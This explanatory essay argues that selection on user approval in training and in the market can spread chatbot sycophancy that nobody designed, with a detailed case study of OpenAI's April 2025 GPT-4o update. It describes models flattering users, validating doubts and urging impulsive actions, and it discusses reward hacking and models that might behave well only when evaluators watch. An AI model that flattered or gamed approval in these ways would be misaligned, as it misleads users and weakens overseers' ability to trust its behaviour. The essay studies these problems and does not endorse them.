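# Market selection of agreeable AI models: how competition for user approval can favour approval-seeking that nobody intended

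## What the argument claims

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, systems that learn to produce text from very large collections of writing. These models tend to agree with the people who use them. Researchers call this sycophancy when a model agrees with, praises or validates a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Companies can make a model more or less agreeable, and commentators disagree about what follows from that. Some say that agreeableness is therefore a product decision, like price or layout, and that an over-flattering chatbot is not a failure of alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as they should. Others reply that users and rival companies determine which setting survives, no matter who picks it. They argue that a company that picks a less pleasing setting loses users until it changes course or a competitor's model replaces its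 own.

The argument is that market selection can favour models that flatter users, even if no designer wanted that, because companies ship, keep and copy the models that win more approval, and people use those models more.

### The commercial explanation

The opposing view, the commercial explanation, is that sycophancy is a product setting that companies choose for business reasons and could change. Sean Goedecke, in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"* (2025), calls it "largely deliberate, in service of maximizing benchmarks and user retention". A dark pattern is a user interface that tricks people into doing things they would rather not do, such as a subscription that takes one click to start but a phone call to cancel. The anthropologist Webb Keane, quoted in Time, also calls sycophancy a dark pattern and describes it as a strategy to produce addictive behaviour.

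Goedecke's best argument for the view compares two models that OpenAI offered at the same time. GPT-4o was the free default for casual users, and o3 served programmers and researchers. In *The case for regulating AI companions*, he reports that GPT-4o was much more sycophantic than o3 and attributes the difference to their audiences. He argues that flattery made GPT-4o more appealing to newcomers but would have made o3 less useful to the people it was for. If he is right, OpenAI matched each model's agreeableness to its market.

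In December 2025, OpenAI gave users controls for ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm, Engadget reported. According to the company's help page, *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, lower warmth gives an answer of the same length and completeness in a more neutral tone. Tone is not the same as agreement, though the two seem to change together in training. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) found in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* that training for warmth raised the chance of a wrong answer by about 7.6 percentage points on plain questions, and by about 11 points when the prompt also stated the user's belief.

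In Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), four former US government technologists point out that sycophancy comes from the training data, the learning process, the wording of prompts and other parts of a larger system, so no single setting turns it on or off. The commercial explanation is consistent with this, because it requires only that companies know how to change the level of sycophancy and would do so if it were profitable.

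Some people accept parts of both sides. Goedecke thinks sycophancy is largely deliberate, but he also expects the incentives behind it to persist even if users are given a "friendliness" slider. He quotes an episode from Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, that can support either side. When Parakhin's team first shipped a memory feature, through which a chatbot kept a profile of each user, they planned to let people see and edit their profiles. Users took offence at entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies", so the team hid the profiles, and Parakhin gave this sensitivity as the reason for a round of "extreme sycophancy" training. The Decoder reports that he also called maintaining a separate, more direct model "too expensive". The training was a decision, as the commercial explanation holds, but users' displeasure and the cost of the alternative left little choice. *AI Sycophancy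 and Decisions* (2026) treats the question as one of supply and demand, in which market forces may raise sycophancy through what companies supply or through what users want.

### Sycophancy, alignment and approval

Agreeableness is a model's tendency to agree with and validate users, whether or not that is warranted, and sycophancy is the unwarranted part. A chatbot that tells a user her proof is correct is being agreeable, and if the proof has a gap, it is also being sycophantic. Telling the two apart requires knowing when agreement was warranted, so the grader used in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) relies on labels for each user claim's validity, its stakes and how open the question is. Where no fact settles the question, researchers need another baseline. Atwell and colleagues propose counting a shift towards the user's stated position as sycophancy if it is larger than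 the shift an ideally rational reasoner would make on the same evidence.

Researchers disagree about which behaviours count as sycophancy. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours by whether a model defers to the user's position or flatters the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through framing, omission and tone. Forty-four of the papers dealt with the plainest case, in which a model gives up a correct answer to agree with a user's mistake. How models rank can depend on which behaviour is tested. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model in SycEval, which tests whether models give in to factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT, which tests for excessive validation in personal advice. Anyone claiming that "models are becoming more sycophantic" therefore needs to specify which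 behaviour they mean.

Alignment, in this debate, is the fit between how an AI system behaves and what its developers intend and its users need. OpenAI writes of "aligning model values with people's welfare", and its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, includes an instruction not to be sycophantic. But what developers intend can differ from what users need. If a company wanted a flattering model because flattery sells, the model could work as the company planned and still be misaligned when judged by users' welfare. Some of the disagreement over the commercial explanation is about which of these measures to use.

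Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model to give answers that people approve of. In its usual form, people compare several answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. A second model learns from these comparisons to predict which answers people will like. The language model then writes many answers, the second model scores them, and the training program adjusts the language model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an over-flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, says that its scores take into account whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. The weight given to users' approval matters because, according to *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), the method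 optimises for approval and not necessarily for truth or helpfulness.

Developers rely on approval because they cannot easily observe what they care about. It may take months to learn whether advice did someone good, whereas a thumbs-up arrives at once. Approval is therefore a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking what people wanted to measure once they make it their target. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) apply the law to machine learning in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, stating that optimising for a proxy can weaken its correlation with the system's purpose.

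A simple model shows precisely how the law applies to agreeableness. Let x be how agreeable a model is, B(x) the benefit to the user, and A(x) the approval the user gives. A chatbot that contradicts everything is useless and unpopular, so at low values of x both curves rise and approval is a good guide to benefit. Suppose benefit peaks at b and approval peaks at a higher level, a. Between b and a, making the model more agreeable increases approval but reduces the benefit to the user. A developer who tracks only A(x) will go past b without any sign that something is wrong.

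### The premises

An evaluator, in what follows, is anyone or anything whose judgement affects which model a company trains or ships or which model people use: a paid rater, an ordinary user, a voter on a public leaderboard, or a scoring model. "Versions" covers candidate updates inside one company as well as the models of rival companies. The argument then runs:

1. Versions of a model differ in agreeableness.
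2. Evaluators approve of agreement beyond the point where it benefits them.
3. Approval decides which versions companies ship and people use.
4. Later versions inherit from the versions that companies shipped and people used.
5. So agreeableness spreads, past the point of benefit, without anyone aiming at it.
6. This is a reason for more concern about alignment. (Many who accept the conclusion in 5 dispute this further step.)

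The argument takes its form from evolutionary biology. Pilgrim and colleagues use Richard Lewontin's account, in which selection requires variation, heredity and differential propagation (some variants leave more copies than others). Premise 1 supplies the variation, premise 3 the differential propagation and premise 4 the heredity. These three premises are not specific to flattery and would equally support an argument that accuracy spreads. Premise 2, which corresponds to a being greater than b in the small model above, gives the process its direction.

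Selection can happen quickly, through training, or slowly, through the market. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) names the training procedure as the most salient selection pressure on today's systems, and adds a slower one, in which developers and users discard and replace models according to how they perform after release. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) treats the fast form as an automated version of the slow one, in which a learning algorithm adjusts a model continuously in response to feedback, whereas the market takes time to eliminate an inferior technology. Premise 3 covers both forms, because a rater's preference during training and a customer's cancelled subscription both show whether people approve of a model.

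Premises 1, 3 and 4 are empirical. Researchers can check the first by giving many models the same prompts, and *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) collects reports of differences by model family and size. The third is about how companies decide what to launch and how users choose between products, so companies hold much of the evidence. The fourth is a claim about engineering practice. A new version may start from an old model's parameters, reuse its training data or scoring model, or copy a rival's successful style. If developers instead started afresh each time, the effects of selection would not accumulate from one version to the next.

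Premise 2 is only partly empirical. Experiments can show what people approve of, but the claim that they approve of too much also requires a view of what benefits them. People may reasonably disagree about whether an hour of comfort was worth a missed correction.

The step from the four premises to the conclusion is conceptual. If the premises hold and no stronger force pushes the other way, the conclusion follows regardless of what the designers intended. The argument gives the direction in which models will change, but not how fast. Daniel Paleka applies the reasoning to product trials, which compare users' reactions to different versions, in *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*. He thinks such trials have so far played no major role in shaping models, since each one yields a single yes or no per proposed update.

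The conclusion is that agreeableness can spread without anyone aiming at it, which leaves open whether some companies do aim at it. Proof that a company set out to build a flattering model would not refute the argument, so an inquiry into executives' intentions cannot settle the dispute by itself. A market in which companies reduced sycophancy and kept their users would count against the argument.

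### Selected behaviour and motive

The premises are about approval-selected behaviour, meaning behaviour that is present because it won approval in the past. They don't refer to anything that goes on inside a model, such as an approval-seeking motive, which is a disposition to work out what will win approval and to act for that reason.

Suppose a company tests two versions of a chatbot that reviews students' essays. One version happens to open every review with praise, students rate it higher, and the company keeps it. The praise is approval-selected, and the model does not need to represent ratings to produce it. A second chatbot also praises essays, but does so because it has inferred that the reader will score the review and likes compliments. This chatbot has an approval-seeking motive. The two may usually write identical reviews, but if both are told that the next reader values harsh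 criticism, the second becomes harsh while the first may go on praising.

In everyday usage, sycophancy implies a motive. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) contrasts the deliberate, goal-directed flattery of people with an AI sycophancy that emerges from training data and optimisation. Early writing on AI safety kept the human sense. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra described sycophants as "people who just want to do whatever it takes to make you ..." (quoted in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, 2026). Most recent empirical work has dropped the assumption of a motive. Ye and colleagues, for example, treat sycophancy as a pattern in outputs because researchers can seldom observe intent. Some papers still move from one sense to the other within a sentence. *Institutional AI* (2026) states that agreeing outperforms disagreeing on preference measures, "so optimization pressure gradually internalizes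 agreeability as a latent objective". The first half describes selection, and the second asserts a motive. That selection produces this motive is a substantial hypothesis. The behavioural selection model, a framework for predicting an AI system's motives from what its training favoured, is an attempt to make this hypothesis precise.

The distinction matters most for the disputed step 6, which people reach in two ways. The first does not assume that the model has a motive. If developers who say they do not want sycophancy keep getting it because users and rivals reward it, then a company's good intentions are a weak safeguard, and the same may be true for traits that are harder to see. An essay on jasmi.news argues similarly that a sycophantic AI was "inevitable" because most people choose enablers, and its writer is more pessimistic about alignment because society has failed to build social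 media feeds it is happy with. The second way depends on the model's motive, since a model that has learned to seek approval might behave well only where an evaluator is looking. Paleka imagines a model that knows it will not reach the public unless it does well in a product trial, and acts accordingly.

A defender of the commercial explanation can resist both routes, the one that attributes no motive to the model and the one that does. The defender can answer the first by saying that a model which flatters because flattery is profitable is doing what its maker's business rewards, so the remedy is regulation or a different business model, not a new science of alignment. The defender can answer the second by saying that behaviour produced by selection is not evidence of a motive until someone shows that the model acts differently when it expects different things to win approval.

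## How selection can produce a trait nobody chose

### Three conditions for selection

Lewontin's three conditions for selection are variation, inheritance and differential success, and none of them requires intention. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) describes his statement of them in *The Units of Selection* (1970) as perhaps the most commonly cited. In Lewontin's statement, inheritance requires only that the success of parents be correlated with that of their offspring. The population evolves while all three conditions hold.

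Lewontin did not specify a mechanism of inheritance, so traits can be inherited through culture as well as genes. He also did not require a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. Selection among chatbots therefore does not require a fixed number of users, only that some versions spread faster than others.

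Selection can act on molecules outside any organism. Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed RNA molecules with the enzyme that copies them, and occasional copying errors produced new variants. In the presence of a chemical that interferes with copying, one variant doubled in 2.0 minutes while the original took 4.1. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. The variant had an advantage only when the chemical was present. Similarly, agreeableness would spread only where evaluators' approval depends on it.

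*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) matches the three conditions to the way developers work. Developers create variation when they mix training data differently or change the objective of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. They create inheritance when they reuse older models. High benchmark scores lead to deployment and funding, and models with more users have more later models built from them. *Evolutionary Pressures*, part of an AI safety textbook, describes the models that people copy most as "more useful-seeming", which could also describe a model that seems more useful than it is.

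*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) points out that people will, at least at first, decide which AI systems receive computing resources and therefore which lineages grow. In this respect, AI development is closer to dog breeding than to selection in the wild. But breeders also get traits they did not select for, because some traits change together. Pilgrim and colleagues showed something similar with language-model agents that answered arithmetic problems in two simulated markets, one that rewarded accuracy and one that rewarded short outputs. The agents evolved undesirable traits that the market rules did not directly reward. Scheming cannot explain the result, because the agents had no opportunity to act strategically towards one another.

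### Firms that look as if they had planned

Economists faced the same question much earlier, when they asked why surviving firms behave as though they had worked out how to maximise profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that they need not have done so. Under uncertainty each action has a range of possible outcomes, so "maximise profit" does not tell a manager what to do. The market still keeps firms that make money and removes firms that lose it, whatever their managers were thinking, so survivors that seem to have adapted to their environment may instead have been selected by it.

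Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows this can predict that all the remaining traffic will soon be on that road, though no traveller chose it for the petrol. If the stations were on a different road, the remaining traffic would be there instead, without any traveller changing course.

His example about wages bears more directly on AI companies. Suppose wages rise and every businessman tells a researcher that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that happened to employ fewer workers per unit of capital now have lower costs and survive more often, so the average ratio of workers to capital falls even though every answer was honest. For the same reason, an executive's sincere denial that the company wanted a flattering chatbot is weak evidence about which chatbots will last.

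Alchian names imitation, innovation and positive profits as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and selection. Firms copy whatever successful rivals seem to have in common, and imperfect copying creates new variation. He argues that the result does not require firms to plan, though he does not deny that they do.

The theory also limits what we can infer from survival. Alchian borrows a calculation from the mathematician Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is back level with the other player. After ten years of eight-hour days, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, by luck alone. So the fact that leading chatbots are agreeable does not show that agreeableness made them leaders. The market can also select only from what firms have tried, so if no company had ever offered a blunt chatbot, we could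 not infer anything about demand for one from its absence.

Smaldino and McElreath's *The natural selection of bad science* (2016) applies this reasoning to research. In their computer model, laboratories differ in the effort they put into each study. More effort means fewer false positives but also fewer papers. New laboratories tend to copy their methods, with small random changes, from laboratories that publish a lot. Over time average effort falls and the share of false findings rises, although no simulated scientist cheats or decides to be careless. The argument about chatbots has the same form, with approval in place of papers and candour in place of effort.

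The model has held up reasonably well. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* rebuilt it without help from the original authors. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) corrected a coding error that had stopped a laboratory's rate of replication from affecting its success, and reported that their conclusions were unchanged. The outcome depends on what the system rewards. The original model assumed that journals rarely publish negative results, and *Open science and modified funding lotteries* extends it to show that different publishing and funding rules can impede the decline. A simulation can show that a process is possible, but not how strong it is in real laboratories, let alone in AI companies.

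### A worked example

An invented example shows how selection on approval can raise quality and sycophancy together. A company has ten candidate versions of a chatbot and ships the one that users approve of most. Each candidate's approval is

A = Q + 0.5S + ε

where Q is real quality, S is excess agreeableness and ε is noise, such as which users happened to take part in the test. All three are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Zero means the average candidate, so a version with positive S is more agreeable than average.

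Because the parts are independent, their variances add: Var(A) = 1 + 0.25 + 1 = 2.25, so the standard deviation of approval is 1.5. On average, the highest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's expected approval is therefore 1.54 × 1.5 = 2.31.

The next step is to find how much of that 2.31 reflects quality. When the parts are normal, the expected value of any part rises in a straight line with the total, and the slope is the part's covariance with the total divided by the total's variance. For Q the slope is 1/2.25, so quality rises by 2.31/2.25 = 1.03. For S it is 0.5/2.25, so agreeableness rises by 0.51. In general, if m is the expected highest of n standard normal draws, a part X that enters approval with weight w rises by

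m × w × Var(X) / SD(A).

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the same split for a score made up of true quality and independent noise. Selecting for a higher score raises both in proportion to their variances.

Suppose the benefit to the user is Q − 0.5S. The winner then increases that benefit by 1.03 − 0.26 = 0.77, so users are better off on balance, even though the company has shipped a more flattering model without measuring flattery.

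Agreeableness accounts for more of the difference in approval between candidates when they barely differ in quality, as might happen after the company has fixed the obvious faults.

| Standard deviation of quality | Rise in quality | Rise in agreeableness | Change in user benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.51 | +0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.68 | −0.28 |

In this example the change in benefit is proportional to Var(Q) − 0.25 Var(S), so picking the most approved version harms users when the standard deviation of quality is below 0.5. Noise and the number of candidates affect the size of the change but not its direction. With 100 candidates m is 2.51, so the gain or harm is about 1.6 times as large as with ten. The same holds for a company that tests many variants on a public leaderboard and keeps the one that scores highest. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026)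 likewise treats the number of sampled answers as a measure of optimisation pressure.

A company could easily miss the change. The correlation between approval and benefit across candidates falls from +0.45 in the top row of the table to −0.34 in the bottom row. If the company had checked early on, it would have correctly found that approval tracked benefit, but relying on that result later would have misled it.

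The formula assumes, among other things, that quality and agreeableness are independent. If they had a correlation of −0.5 in the top row, because flattering versions tended to be worse, selection would not raise agreeableness at all. A positive correlation would make agreeableness rise more. With a correlation of 0.3, picking the best of ten would raise it by about 0.33 even if users gave it no weight and approval were simply Q + ε, just as breeders who select for one trait also change the traits linked to it.

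The table's results also depend on the normal distribution, which makes extreme values rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) examines a measure equal to the goal plus an error. Normally distributed errors produce only a weak Goodhart effect. If extreme errors are common enough, and more common than extreme values of the goal, the correlation between measure and goal turns negative among the highest scores. Selection could therefore be more harmful than the table indicates if a few versions win very high approval for reasons unrelated to quality.

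### When approval has a peak

The example also assumes that every extra unit of agreeableness wins the same extra approval. If a company repeated the selection with each winner as the next starting point, its chatbot would become more agreeable without limit. Users would presumably tire of such a chatbot long before that. To allow for this, let S now measure agreeableness relative to the first model the company shipped, and replace the term 0.5S with

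0.5S − 0.25S².

The slope of this curve is 0.5 − 0.5S, which is zero at S = 1. Below 1, a slightly more agreeable version wins more approval than a slightly less agreeable one, so successive winners become more agreeable. Above 1, the less agreeable version wins more approval, so agreeableness falls. Once the current model is at 1, variants on either side do equally badly, and agreeableness fluctuates around that level. Lewontin describes the same condition in biology, where the fitness of parents and offspring is no longer correlated in a population at equilibrium under selection.

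At the peak, agreeableness contributes 0.25 more approval than at the start but reduces the benefit to users by 0.5. If the argument from selection is right, the result should therefore be a stable excess of agreeableness, whose size depends on the evaluators, rather than flattery that keeps increasing. This makes the argument harder to test, because a constant level of sycophancy over several years could mean either that selection is absent or that it has already raised sycophancy to its stable level.

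The peak can also move. For a curve bS − cS², it lies at S = b/(2c). With c = 0.25, if users learned to distrust compliments and b fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the peak would drop from 1 to 0.2, and selection that had made models more agreeable would make them less so. Experiments are needed to determine whether real users' approval peaks, and at what level.

Approval may also have more than one peak. Alchian compares trial and error to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may have to go down before it can reach the top of the mound. A frank chatbot might eventually earn more approval than a flattering one, perhaps because users came to trust its praise. But if the versions in between earned less approval, a company that moved in small steps and dropped every version that lost approval would never reach the frank one.

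### From approval to market share

Selection can also take place between companies. Suppose, again as an invented example, that two rival chatbots start with equal numbers of users and differ only in agreeableness. The more agreeable one keeps 90% of its users each month and the other keeps 88%. After a year, the first has 28% of its original users (0.90¹²) and the second has 22% (0.88¹²), so the more agreeable chatbot has about 31% more of them left.

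Retention alone would not drive the less agreeable chatbot out of the market. If both attract the same number of new users every month, each settles at a stable size, equal to that number divided by the share of users who leave each month. The more agreeable chatbot levels off at ten months' worth of new users and the other at about 8.3, a lead of 20%.

The lead will keep growing only if it helps the leading chatbot gain more users. Existing users might recruit others, for example, or revenue might pay for a better product. Even then the process can be slow. If users who stay bring in new ones at the same rate for both chatbots, an agreeable newcomer with 1% of the market and the retention advantage above would need about 17 years to reach half. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more general model, in which selection may take many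 generations when the favoured type is initially rare or its advantage is small.

By comparison, a trial of ten candidates raises agreeableness in a single round. The market step therefore probably matters more through how companies respond to retention figures than through one company's product gradually replacing another's. A company that copies its rival's tone after one bad quarter spreads the trait much faster than customers could by leaving.

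### Types of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which a measure such as approval can diverge from the goal behind it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Most of the case described here is regressional or extremal, types which require only selection on the measure.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because anyone who selects on an imperfect measure also selects on its errors. In the top row of the table, noise contributes 1.03 of the winner's 2.31 points of approval, as much as quality does. If the company tested the winner again on new users, the winner's expected approval would be 1.28. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. By itself it causes disappointment rather than harm, since with independent, normally distributed noise a higher score still predicts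 a better model on average. Agreeableness does more damage than noise because it raises approval while lowering benefit.

In extremal Goodhart, selection moves into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. The earlier two-curve model has such a region between b and a, where approval still rises but benefit falls. Manheim and Garrabrant attribute some cases to measures fitted on a limited range of observations. A company that learned what users like from mildly agreeable models has little evidence about very agreeable ones.

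Causal Goodhart requires someone to intervene in a way that breaks the link between measure and goal. Suppose a company notices that friendly conversations get more thumbs-ups, so it has its chatbot add compliments to every answer. If those conversations were friendly because the chatbot had solved the user's problem, the compliments may raise approval without solving any problems.

The adversarial type involves another agent with its own goals. The operator of a public leaderboard faces this problem when a company tunes its model to please voters. A company would face the same problem with its own chatbot only if the chatbot had an approval-seeking motive.

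### Optimising against a reward model

Researchers have measured Goodhart effects most closely in reward models, the scoring models used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The classic study, by Gao and colleagues in 2022, used models much smaller than today's. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's choices. Then they optimised against each proxy, either by generating many answers and keeping the one it scored highest (best-of-n sampling) or by reinforcement learning.

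The gold score first rose and then fell as optimisation continued. For best-of-n sampling it followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of chosen answers has moved from the original model's. The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and the gold score peaks at d = α/2β. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their scores held up for longer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites later work in which this rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of methods like best-of-n.

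Independent normal noise cannot produce a fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart. One remedy is to periodically collect new human feedback and train a new reward model on it. According to their formula for reinforcement learning, this delays the fall but leaves regressional effects in place. It also does little to prevent sycophancy if the people giving the new feedback like agreement as much as the previous group did.

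More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) examined how much additional preference data helps in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Across that 500-fold increase in data, the square root grew by only about 40%. They also found that reward optimisation behaves much like choosing among independent normal draws on the basis of noisy preferences. This gives some empirical support to the worked example as a picture of training, but only for how gains grow with selection, not for the weight that users place on agreement.

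Both studies use a model as the standard of truth, which limits what they can show about sycophancy. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels people give and what they actually want. Flattery is one such mismatch, because if raters prefer flattering answers, even a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would favour a flattering chatbot.

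## How user feedback decides which version a company ships

A flattering version of a chatbot can emerge from training and pass every later check before release. This happened in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, an unusually well-documented case. OpenAI published two accounts, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the decision to release the update in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* for the New York Times. The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. The accounts agree on most of the events but differ on how plainly staff had warned about flattery before the launch.

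### The stages of an update

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness during the model's first year in ChatGPT. Engineers often tried many small changes to the training process separately and then combined them in a single model. For each update, they started from an existing base model, fine-tuned it on ideal answers written by people or existing models, and then applied reinforcement learning. When existing models write the answers, a new version can inherit their manner.

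During reinforcement learning, users' approval is one of several reward signals, and the model's behaviour depends on how much weight the engineers give each one. OpenAI calls the choice of signals a difficult question and says it is always experimenting with new signals.

The finished candidate then goes through offline evaluations, which score its answers to fixed sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI treats the scores as a proxy for how useful people will find the model. For the April update, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, and the company kept the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. Users did not directly choose this shortlist, but it may have made their later judgement more sensitive to flattery. Versions that have all done well on the same tests probably differ little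 in quality, so agreeableness accounts for more of the difference in approval.

Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm a malicious user might do with the model's help. OpenAI also measured hallucination (stating invented facts) and deception, though it used those results more to track overall progress than to block a launch. Flattery did not fit this approach, because the user means no harm and usually likes the answer.

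Experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well also talk to each candidate, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". They judge whether the model feels helpful and respectful and keeps to the company's stated values. They rely partly on taste, but they can object to an answer that a user would enjoy.

The company then runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users. It compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the Times that OpenAI had hired an audience-measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the product, and that this was controversial inside OpenAI at the time. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure. A return visit is an ambiguous sign of approval, since people may come back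 because the chatbot solved a problem or because they enjoyed talking to it. Hannah Wong, OpenAI's spokesperson, gave the favourable interpretation that users return because ChatGPT is useful.

### The version called HH

A version that staff came to call HH won the April 2025 A/B test. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. Neither OpenAI nor the Times has said how large the advantage was.

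Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. A team member told the Times that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. OpenAI's account lists expert trials before A/B tests, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries place this check after the A/B test. Either way, the testers objected before OpenAI decided to launch.

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back HH, an update with good evaluations and A/B results, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched HH because the users who had tried it responded well, and a week later called this the wrong decision. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day.

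Users immediately began complaining that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI traced the change partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data. Each of these had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

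Changes that are harmless individually can add up in this way. Suppose, for example, that the primary signal takes 0.30 points off an answer for an unearned compliment, and each of three changes to the training adds 0.12 points back. With any one change, the compliment still lowers the score by 0.18 points, but with all three it raises the score by 0.06, so training encourages it. Engineers who tested each change separately would not find the problem.

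OpenAI's two posts differ on whether training on user ratings was new. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes the ratings as an ordinary part of how the company teaches its models, while the second presents them as an additional signal introduced in this update. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was surprised that OpenAI appeared to be using the ratings this way for the first time, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. If he is right, the flattery appeared as soon as the company gave users' ratings a direct role in training. That would support the argument from selection, but the update also changed memory and data, so the effect of the ratings can't be isolated.

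OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o "for a while", and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work had not yet reached the people who approved updates. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, so testing for it was feasible.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. The next day it started to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The company could change the prompt within hours, but it later noted in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that prompts affect a model's answers less than further training does.

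### Back to GG

The version that OpenAI restored, which staff called GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI could have restored an earlier version, but it would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. It kept GG and adjusted its system prompt.

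The milder flattery survived because it came in the same model as abilities the company wanted. A rollback undoes only the latest update, so if several updates in a row have each made a model somewhat more agreeable, the previous version is a poor standard of balance, even though OpenAI described GG at the time as having "more balanced" behaviour.

GG also matters for judging harm. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was available to everyone for only about four days, and some of the worst conversations began in March, so HH is unlikely to account for most of these cases. The cases also don't show by themselves that sycophancy caused the crises, but they make it harder to treat April's update as an isolated accident that the rollback fixed.

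### Why the A/B test missed the problem

Users in the A/B test liked HH, but many users complained after the launch. Timing may partly explain the difference. A thumbs-up records how someone felt about one answer, and a person may enjoy compliments at first but tire of them later. OpenAI said in its first post that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

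The complaints may also have come from a minority. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute them to OpenAI's "most vocal users", who may differ from the people in the test. If 80% of users rate a new version one point higher than the old one and 20% rate it two points lower, the average rating rises by 0.4 points, and the new version wins a simple vote four to one. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so that 20% would be 100 million people. OpenAI conceded that a single default personality could not suit everyone.

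If people tire of flattery, a longer test would have favoured a franker version, and better measurement could fix much of the problem. But most users may have gone on liking HH, in which case a longer test would have picked it again, and OpenAI withdrew it because a vocal minority could damage its reputation. The published accounts do not settle which explanation is right.

The reversal shows that approval of flattery has a limit, at least when the flattery is blatant enough to ridicule in public. GG's flattery stayed within that limit. This is roughly what one would expect if approval peaks when a model is moderately too agreeable, though a single episode is weak evidence for any particular curve. Because the reversal was a response to disapproval, it does not show that companies can ignore what users reward.

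### What OpenAI intended

OpenAI's written policy clearly opposed sycophancy. In February 2025, according to The Decoder, the Model Spec already called for a "firm sounding board" rather than a "sponge that doles out praise". The edition that OpenAI (2025) published on 11 April, two weeks before HH, had a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". It prohibited the model from changing its position merely to agree with a user and from telling even white lies. In one of its examples, praising a haiku without mentioning that it had the wrong number of syllables counted as a violation.

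The policy, the quick reversal, the lack of a test and the update's stated aims all fit the view that nobody intended the flattery. Engineers were trying to improve science, coding, intuition and memory, and the company wanted a default personality that felt "more intuitive and effective". OpenAI called the effects of HH unintended, and no account describes an instruction to make the model more flattering or a candidate that was rejected because it was too blunt. Such evidence would best support the claim that the company wanted flattery.

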